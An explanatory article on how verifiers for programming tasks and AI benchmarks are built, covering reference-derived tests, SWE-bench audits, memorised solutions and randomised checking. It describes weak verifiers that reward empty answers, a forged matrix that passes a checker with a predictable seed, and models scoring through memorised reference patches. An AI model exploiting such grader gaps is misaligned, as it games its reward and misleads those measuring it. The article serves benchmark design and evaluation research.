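# Verifiers that check outputs and tests built from a reference solution

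## What a verifier is and the two ways to build one

A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer to a task is right. Programming contests use verifiers to judge entries, and AI developers use them to score and train models. The builder of a verifier can take the standard of correctness from one existing solution or from a statement of what any solution must do.

The task is the work to be done, such as "write a program that puts these jobs in a workable order". The specification describes what a correct answer must do, in words or in a formal language. A reference solution is one answer that the task's author knows or believes to be correct, usually because the author wrote it. Papers on AI benchmarks also call it the gold solution.

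In programming, a test is a short piece of code that runs another program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If a function is supposed to double a number, a test might call it with 4 and fail unless it returns 8. Many verifiers are sets of such tests, and a submission passes only if it passes all of them. The 8 is easy to work out from the specification, but for a harder function, the test's author will often run the reference solution and copy its output. Tests written alongside one reference solution, or whose expected results come from it, are called reference-derived tests. An output checker instead checks whether the answer or its behaviour satisfies the specification, however the answer was produced.

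### What AI developers use verifiers for

In a benchmark the verifier produces the score, so a fault in the verifier looks like a fault in the model. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive software framework around the model, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from fixing the grader.

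In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that sell them training tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader, and buyers use it mainly for training but can also use it for benchmarking. Interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Barber and Denain compare this with an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task during training, so a bad grader can waste more money on computing than the task cost.

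### The two errors

Let *S* be the set of all correct answers to a task and *A* the set of answers the verifier accepts. A perfect verifier has *A* = *S*. False rejects are the correct answers it rejects (*S* minus *A*), and false accepts are the wrong answers it accepts (*A* minus *S*). A verifier can make either kind of error alone, or both.

Suppose the task is to choose an order in which to run three jobs, A, B and C (job A is unrelated to the set *A*). The specification requires A and B to run before C. Two answers are correct, ABC and BAC, and the task's author happened to write down ABC.

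A test that expects the author's answer accepts ABC and rejects BAC, which is a false reject. Now replace it with a check for violated dependencies, one that fails a list only if C stands ahead of A or B in it. ABC and BAC both pass and CAB fails, so the check looks right. But the empty list passes as well, because a list with no jobs in it has none out of order. So does AB, which leaves out C, and so does C on its own. If each list may use a job at most once, there are 16 possible submissions, and they divide like this:

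| Verifier | Accepted | False rejects | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails only lists with C ahead of A or B | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Accepts everything | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 2 | 0 |

One more condition, that every job appear exactly once, removes the eight false accepts in the second row.

The other three rows are less artificial than they look. In *VerifierBench*, a benchmark of how well AI agents write verifiers, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) require every set of test cases to expose a verifier that always accepts, one that always rejects, and one that accepts only the reference solution. They also explain that writing a verifier is harder than it sounds because it must accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones, while a solver needs only one valid solution.

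The dependency check is a common type of check, one that tests a necessary condition for correctness. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with such checks, which are often easy to write when full correctness is hard to verify. Failing one is evidence that the answer is wrong, but passing means only that the check found none of the faults it looks for.

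Published benchmarks have also accepted empty outputs. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes some airline tasks that are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses counted as successful on these tasks. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Benchmark builders can test for this fault by submitting empty outputs themselves. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional engineering software, included 21 empty deliveries in the audit of its verifiers, which rejected them all.

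The usual names for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", have opposite meanings in reinforcement learning and software testing. In reinforcement learning, a false positive is a wrong response that earns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, uses the term this way. In software testing, the "positive" is the alarm, so a false positive is a test that fails on a correct program, and a false negative is a test that passes on a faulty one. *OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues), a tool for improving such tests, plants deliberate faults in a program to reveal false negatives. "False accept" and "false reject" mean the same thing in both fields.

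How much an error matters in training depends on how often it occurs. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong response and ρ⁻ for the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts every answer or rejects every answer has J = 0 and provides no training signal. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

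This tidy account assumes that errors depend only on whether the response is correct. In the job example they depend on which response it is, and the effect on training is different. Take Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose the model's four attempts are ABC, BAC, CAB and the empty list. The test that expects ABC gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. ABC lands 0.75 above the average, and BAC lands 0.25 below it, level with the wrong answer CAB. Training makes both less likely. The dependency check gives 1, 1, 0 and 1, and now the empty list gets the same upward push as the two correct answers. (The method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers and not their sign.)

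### From matching text to checking properties

The simplest verifier compares the submission with the reference as text, so it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", even though the two are equal. More careful programming prevents only some of these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Programming contests also use looser comparisons. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026), written for contests in the style of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, describes a default tool that compares output word by word, can ignore letter case and spacing, and allows a tolerance on decimal numbers.

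Other tests run the submission but call its functions by the names used in the reference solution. Suppose the reference solution to the job task is a function named `order_jobs`, which the author's tests import and call. A submission with an equally good function named `schedule` fails before that function runs. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise this objection to SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes whose tests come from the developers' original fixes and assume that certain functions exist and take certain arguments. They argue that such grading is fair only when the task description is so specific that it leaves the solver no real choice.

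A verifier can ignore names and check only results. It runs the reference and the submission on the same inputs, through an interface specified in the task description, and compares their outputs. Whether this is fair depends on how many correct outputs each input has. In "Geometry Rush", one of the contest problems that Verhoeff and colleagues print, a player steers a point between obstacles, and the program must find the lowest and highest positions at which the point can cross the finish line. Each input has one correct answer, so all correct programs print the same thing and the comparison causes no false rejects. If the problem had asked for a winning route, two correct programs could print different routes, and comparison with the judges' output would fail at least one of them.

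Comparing results can let wrong programs through as well, if the inputs are badly chosen. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the function relu(x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero would pass. They found that weak input generation led KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, to overstate agents' success by 31 percentage points. Verhoeff and colleagues warn that a program can also pass by guessing the answers to yes/no questions, unless the judges prepare enough separate test cases.

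An output checker needs no expected output. It reads the input and the submitted output and tests whether the output has the properties the specification requires. Contest judges write one, called a custom output validator, when the standard comparison is inadequate. Writing one is extra work, and Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a standard for distributing contest problems, makes it optional but requires every package to contain at least one accepted solution.

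A verifier can run the submitted code and still depend on the reference solution. Tests that call `order_jobs` and tests that compare results both run the submission, but both will fail a program that returns BAC if the expected value came from a reference that returned ABC. The origin of each expectation determines whether a test depends on the reference. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) traces the common failure to verifiers "built backwards from one answer" instead of from the instruction.

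Ordinary executable tests can also follow the specification. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), where coding agents work on a networked game engine, 1,032 of the 1,114 hidden tests map to behavioural requirements stated in the task descriptions. This mapping does not show that the tests accept every valid submission, which has to be checked by running them on valid submissions that differ from the reference solution. A reference solution is still useful when the verifier is built from the specification. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task because a known working answer proves that the task is solvable and that the graders are set up correctly.

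Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong outputs or reject right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on which family it belongs to. In the studies they collected, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers accepted very few wrong answers but rejected 7% to 14% of right ones on average, while unit tests for code erred mostly by accepting wrong programs.

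### The oracle problem

Software testers worked on this difficulty for decades before anyone trained language models on it. They call it the oracle problem: the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. An oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine what the right result is, or whether a given result is right. The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues note that researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the generation of test inputs, with much success, but that none of those advances settles whether the resulting outputs are right. A script can generate a million sets of jobs and dependencies overnight, but each resulting schedule still has to be checked. In the extreme case, people write a program to learn an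 answer in the first place, so nobody has a right answer to compare its output with.

Barr and colleagues define the two errors as failures of soundness and completeness. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*A* lies inside *S*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (*S* lies inside *A*). The test that expects ABC is sound but incomplete, and the dependency check is complete but unsound. Barr and colleagues hold that real oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. Both definitions refer to a "ground truth", an ideal oracle that is always right and that nobody has outside trivial cases. Estimating a verifier's errors therefore requires a judgement of correctness from outside the verifier, and that judgement can be wrong too.

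The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them, the oracle is a formal specification. In another 245, it is derived from other sources, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second program that a different team wrote, or a metamorphic relation, which links the results of several runs when no single right result is known. Another 76 rely on general knowledge, for example that a crash is nearly always a fault. The last 56 are about reducing the work of a person who has to judge because no automatic oracle exists.

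A reference solution serves as the second program in this scheme. A tester who sees two independent programs disagree has to investigate, since either may be wrong, but a benchmark normally counts every disagreement with the reference against the submission.

Requiring the reference solution's exact output is sometimes right. Regression testing, which checks that a change to a program has not broken what already worked, assumes that the previous version handles existing functions correctly. Suppose a company is replacing an old scheduling program, and the task is to return exactly the order that the old program returns, which is ABC. Under this new specification, *S* contains only ABC. BAC is therefore wrong, and the same test that expects ABC now has no errors.

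So a reference solution is one member of *S*, possibly among many, whereas an existing program that defines correct behaviour determines what *S* contains. This difference affects how bugs are handled. If a reference solution violates the specification, its author corrects both the solution and the tests. But if the old scheduler mishandles job names with spaces, a replacement has to mishandle them the same way, unless the specification makes an exception.

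## Tests written alongside a single reference solution

The best-known tests derived from reference solutions in AI are those in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark. Its 2,294 tasks, along with their reference solutions and tests, come from fixes that programmers had already made to 12 open-source Python projects. Larger benchmarks and training sets have since used the same method.

### How SWE-bench turns a merged code change into a task

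The projects are on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. A user who finds a problem describes it in an issue. Someone with a fix proposes it in a pull request, which is a set of changes to the project's files, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests change the project's tests as well as the program. SWE-bench uses the changes to the program as the reference solution and the changes to the tests as part of the verifier.

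The AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's files from before the fix, and edits those files to produce a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, neither of which the agent sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution applied, so passing them should mean that the patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference solution, so a failure suggests that the patch broke something that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

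Benchmarks of this kind admit a task after checking that the reference solution passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves only that one correct patch can pass. Other correct patches may still fail, and wrong ones may pass.

### Why developers' tests judge other people's solutions badly

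A developer who writes a test for a fix knows how the fix works and wants the test to catch any later change that undoes it. The test can call a helper function by name or compare an error message word for word, because both are already in the project. A colleague who later renames the function also updates the test. Such a test is unfair only when someone outside the project has to pass it without seeing it.

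In the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The project's developers chose to phase out the setting and settled the wording of a warning while discussing the pull request. The test requires that exact warning, including its version numbers. An agent that reads the issue and makes `copy` work fails the test, as does one that guesses the developers' plan but words the warning differently. Zhang and colleagues call such a test a fair regression test but a wrong label for training, because it separates patches by information the agent never had.

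OpenAI tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions, and 68.3% failed the screening overall. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

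### What OpenAI's audit found in 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked every flaw that any of them reported.

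OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow, enforcing implementation details and so failing many working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for functions that weren't in the problem description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

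These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 problems, or 82 in all, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Narrow and wide tests alone account for 75 problems, or 15%. Both figures are minimums for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and tests for those problems could still reject correct solutions that differ from o3's.

The problem pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignored type hints, which are notes that record what kind of value a variable holds. The user who reported this gave a small class as an example and asked for "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. The merged fix happened to add a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the first lines of the new test file import it. Python stops with an error when it cannot find a name that a file imports, so none of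 the tests in that file run for a patch without a `get_annotation` function, even if it produces a perfect diagram. A verifier could instead have run Pyreverse on the user's example and checked the diagram for the type.

The tests in sympy-18199 are too wide because they cover three issues, while the agent reads about only one. The function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as a given number *a* when divided by *p*. The issue the agent reads says that the function misses a root when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, when *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, *x* = 0 is a root, because 0⁵ and 289 (17 × 17) both leave remainder 0. The pull request also fixed two other issues and extended the function to composite (non-prime) values of *p*. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

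The SymPy tests check only the numbers that an existing function returns, but the expected values depend on all the changes in the pull request. OpenAI has since renamed the two categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The second name implies that the description is at fault, and adding the two missing issues to it would have made these tests fair.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

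Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Extending that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, or 10% if the problems that only one or two of the five submissions had solved are included.

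The upper estimate of 10% is 50 problems. If 35% of suspect problems are invalid, it takes about 143 suspect problems to yield 50 invalid ones, which is close to the 138 in OpenAI's pool. The difference between 10% and 16.4% therefore comes almost entirely from the share of suspect problems counted as invalid, 35% against 59.4%.

Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. If the 40 problems were a random sample, a 35% result is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 50%. Lenient judging doesn't explain it either. Brand and Denain write that they judged strictly to get an upper bound, and they counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. The most likely explanation is the amount of checking. At least six engineers looked at each of OpenAI's problems, and a single report of a flaw triggered a second review. A reviewer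 can easily miss an unfair test, because noticing one requires imagining a correct solution that nobody has written yet.

A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), gave two language models the issue text and the tests, without the reference solution, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The study flagged a task as flawed only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier human reviews or agents' results had classified, this method flagged 89% of the flawed ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 117, or 23%, which is consistent with OpenAI's 16.4% as a minimum. In one flagged task, django-16667, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test expects the string "0-0-0", so it rejects a fix that stops the crash by returning the values as entered, even though the field already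 does this with other invalid dates.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions. Of these, 61% passed. Some of the passing patches are probably wrong, because when the model had to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches there passed too. If every newly passing patch is correct, each of the 30 submissions gains between 33 and 60 solved tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

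### Wrong patches that pass

The same tests also accept some incorrect patches. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) retested the 877 patches with which three coding agents had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of the projects' test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the reference solution passed. Excluding these patches lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

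They then looked for faults that no developer had written a test for. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the reference solution and the agent's patch and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One agent's patch addresses an issue with SymPy's two-dimensional points. Creating a point with real coordinates raised an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic simplification was off. The reference solution corrects the check for imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off, which removes the error but also allows points with imaginary coordinates. The tests don't cover such points.

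The 29.6% includes some correct patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently and found 22 certainly wrong, 4 certainly correct and 51 that they could not decide. One of the undecided patches is for matplotlib-25311, where saving a figure to a file caused a crash because one of its attributes, the canvas, could not be saved. Both the patch and the reference solution stop the crash, but after reloading, the canvas is empty under the patch and still available under the reference. The issue does not specify which behavior the user needs. Counting only the certain cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by roughly 6 points.

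A difference from the reference is therefore a reason to consult the specification. The auditing instructions in *TestJack* (2026), a method for checking coding benchmarks, make the specification the authority and call the reference patch "only a convenience oracle". Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule that needs less judgement. They count a passing patch as wrong only if two language models call it incorrect and a script gives the same output on the original code and the reference solution but a different output on the patch. This means the patch has changed something that the reference solution left unchanged. The rule does not detect incomplete fixes, but they still counted 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches as wrong. Those patches came from a small model working on training tasks, so the figure does not apply to the strongest agents.

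False accepts raise scores and false rejects lower them, but the two don't necessarily cancel out for any given system. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the top 30 submissions, changing the rank of all 30.

### What the errors do in training

Zhang and colleagues' patches came from an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. For each check that looked unfair, an AI agent wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the detail the check enforced. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix, which happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. Language models judged whether the rejected fixes were reasonable, though two human reviewers checked 45 of the suspect details and agreed in 33 cases that the issue and the code left them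 open.

The flawed tasks were concentrated among those that looked hardest. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of the tasks that their 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. The tasks it never solved do little damage, because Zhang and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Under that method, the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores zero, and the attempts only waste computing time. The harm comes from flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, because they reward only the correct patches that happen to match an unstated detail.

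Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on a newer benchmark. Dropping the never-solved tasks, a common shortcut, brought no such gain, and neither did adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches. The second result suggests that false rejects did more harm than false accepts in this setting.

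### How memorised solutions help

A narrow test requires details that a solver cannot work out from the task. A model can still supply them if it has seen the reference solution, and SWE-bench's reference solutions are in public repositories that AI companies use as training data.

OpenAI noticed this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after writing in its reasoning that the web framework Django had perhaps introduced the parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1. A programmer who understood the problem equally well but had never read Django's release notes would have had no reason to choose that name.

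To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced reference solutions or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash gave the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting these scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

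In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how memorization affects scores. Human experts gradually revealed each issue to a model and checked its answers for details they had not yet revealed. Each model tested recalled specific contents of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise left scores unchanged on issues more recent than the models, so the disguise alone had not made the tasks harder. However, the drop reflects both memory of particular fixes and general familiarity with a well-known project.

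### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less affected by memorisation. For the open-source part, it chose projects with strict copyleft licences, hoping that fewer of them would end up in training data. To address the `get_annotation` problem, it gave each of the 731 public tasks written requirements and a list of the interfaces that the solution must provide.

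The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate panel of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). The audit again found overly strict tests and missing requirements, along with misleading prompts and weak tests that barely check the feature. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

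Other audits from the same year found similar problems. The two language models in Aggarwal and Hu's study flagged 35% of the public tasks. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, had found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the trials it reviewed. Datacurve's figure is a share of attempts, while the others are shares of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with them.

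In October, Scale AI and the company Reflection AI released a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe changes to 480 of the 731 tasks, which they repaired or discarded for these reasons:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
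| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but more than half of it is due to problems with the grading setup, mostly scripts that ran far more tests than the task needed. The first three rows are the most similar to OpenAI's categories and add up to 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents found.

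Dan and colleagues rewrote the instructions and, with one exception, left the hidden tests unchanged. The instructions now have to state any tested behaviour that the reference solution added. For example, one task asks for a scanner of installed macOS applications. When an application's name was unreadable, the original instruction led agents to report the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. They changed the instruction to require removing the `.app` ending. When an audit led to such a change, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instruction. The change went ahead only if that solution passed.

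This repair narrows the set of correct answers until it fits the tests. `Sample.app`, a defensible answer under the old instruction, is wrong under the new one. The repair doesn't work for some tests that depend on how the reference solution's code is written, because describing that code in the instruction would give the solution away. Dan and colleagues discarded those tasks. Better instructions also don't fix weak tests. In one discarded task, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

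After the repairs, the best system solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that no system they tried had solved in the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so most of the earlier failures were due to faults in the benchmark.

### The case for using developers' tests anyway

Tests from pull requests are plentiful, and nobody has to commission them. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million included tests, and about 806,000 of those were also linked to an issue. Software then selected projects, installed them, ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped tasks with unclear issues. This left 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects in 20 programming languages, without a person checking any individual task.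 At the $200 to $2,000 that AI laboratories pay for a commissioned task, that many would cost between $6 million and $64 million.

Badertdinov and colleagues report that in a trial with seven models they found tests that rely on names missing from the task description. They attach a warning to tasks where they suspect this fault and provide the names and signatures that the tests call, so users can add them to the description or leave the task out. Careful repair by people is practical on a smaller scale. The 23 engineers who reviewed the 200 tasks flagged in the audits of SWE-bench Pro needed 404 hours, about two hours per task.

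Developers' tests also come from real work. The issues describe problems that users had, and the maintainers accepted the fixes. This is a solid argument for pass-to-pass tests, because a bug fix should leave the rest of the program working, and the existing tests record what the maintainers meant by "working". It is a weaker argument for the benchmark as a whole. Brand and Denain note that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour, and that nearly half of the tasks come from Django. Gorinova and colleagues add that the method selects for clearly written issues with cleanly merged fixes, whereas developers also ask agents to design an interface or choose between architectures.

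Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks and does not use pull requests. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are new, and each has a hand-written verifier that checks observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation.

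## Checking an answer directly against its specification

A complete checker for the job-ordering task takes five lines of Python:

```python
def check(jobs, dependencies, answer):
    if sorted(answer) != sorted(jobs): return False
    place = {job: i for i, job in enumerate(answer)}
    return all(place[a] < place[b]
               for a, b in dependencies)
```

Here `jobs` holds A, B and C, and `dependencies` holds the pairs (A, C) and (B, C), where the left job in each pair must run first. The second line sorts the submitted list and the list of jobs and compares them, which catches a missing, repeated or invented job. The third line records each job's position, and the rest checks that the jobs in every pair are in the right order.

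| Submission | Every job exactly once | Dependencies respected |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, BAC | Yes | Yes |
| ACB, BCA, CAB, CBA | Yes | No |
| Empty list, AB, C | No, a job is missing | Yes |
| AABC | No, A appears twice | Yes |
| ABCD | No, D is not a job | Yes |
| CA | No, B is missing | No |

A small mistake in the code can make it accept a wrong answer. For example, if the programmer compares the two lists as sets, which ignore repeats, AABC passes. But the code doesn't favor the author's own answer over other correct ones, because that answer appears nowhere in it. Ten jobs with no dependencies have 3,628,800 correct orders, and the same five lines accept them all.

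The function checks one answer to one input. If the task is to write a program that orders jobs, the verifier has to run that program on many sets of jobs and check each result. A program that fails only on untested sets will still pass.

### Checking a result for less than it costs to compute

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of this kind of checking in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests whether a program's result on one particular input is right, without proving the whole program correct. It is a separate program that receives the input, may make random choices, and may run the original program on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if the original program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the result on this input is wrong. It may do either if the result is right but the original program fails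 on some other input.

Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own running time to grow more slowly than the program's. This stops the checker from solving the problem again, perhaps with the same bug. The job checker doesn't meet this requirement, because a good program can order jobs about as fast as any checker can verify the order. For other problems, checking is much faster than solving.

The standard example is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product *Z* of matrices *X* and *Y* with about 3*n*² multiplications. The checker picks a list *r* of *n* random zeros and ones. It multiplies *Y* by *r*, then *X* by the result, and compares this with *Z* times *r*, so it never has to multiply *X* by *Y*.

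Let *X* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *Y* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose someone submits a *Z* with 51 in place of 50. For *r* = (1, 1), *Y* times *r* is (11, 15), and *X* times that is (41, 93). But *Z* times *r* is (41, 94), so the checker rejects. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *X*(*Yr*) | *Zr* | Verdict |
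|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

A wrong *Z* never passes more than half the time. Let *D* be the true product minus *Z*. If *Z* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row, and the checker accepts only if that row times *r* is zero. Now hold all of *r* fixed except the digit that multiplies *d*. Switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so at most one of the two settings can give zero. After *k* independent trials, the chance of a false accept is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a million for 20 trials. A correct *Z* always passes if the arithmetic is exact. (With rounded decimals the checker needs a tolerance, and very small errors then get through.)

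For *n* = 1,000, those 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a billion. Faster multiplication methods exist, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even OpenAI's latest takes slightly more than *n*²·²⁵ steps, which still grows faster than *n*².

The guarantee depends on the supplier choosing *Z* before learning *r*. Someone who knows that *r* will be (1, 1) can compute *X*(*Yr*) = (41, 93) with as little computation as the checker uses, then submit the matrix with rows (41, 0) and (93, 0). This matrix always passes, though all four of its entries are wrong. Programmers often fix the random seed to make test results repeatable, but in a verifier this makes *r* predictable. Drawing a fresh *r* after each submission prevents this.

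### Answers that need evidence

Suppose the job list has a third dependency, that C must run before A. Now no order works, and the right answer is "impossible". The five-line checker can't check that answer, because it contains no order. But a solver that finds the loop can also output it, in this case that A must run before C and C must run before A. The checker then only has to confirm that both dependencies are in the input.

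Evidence of this kind is called a certificate, and an algorithm that supplies one with every answer is called a certifying algorithm. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues collected many examples in their 2011 survey *Certifying Algorithms*. Even if the solver is complicated or buggy, the user has to trust only the checker and the argument that a valid certificate guarantees that the answer is correct.

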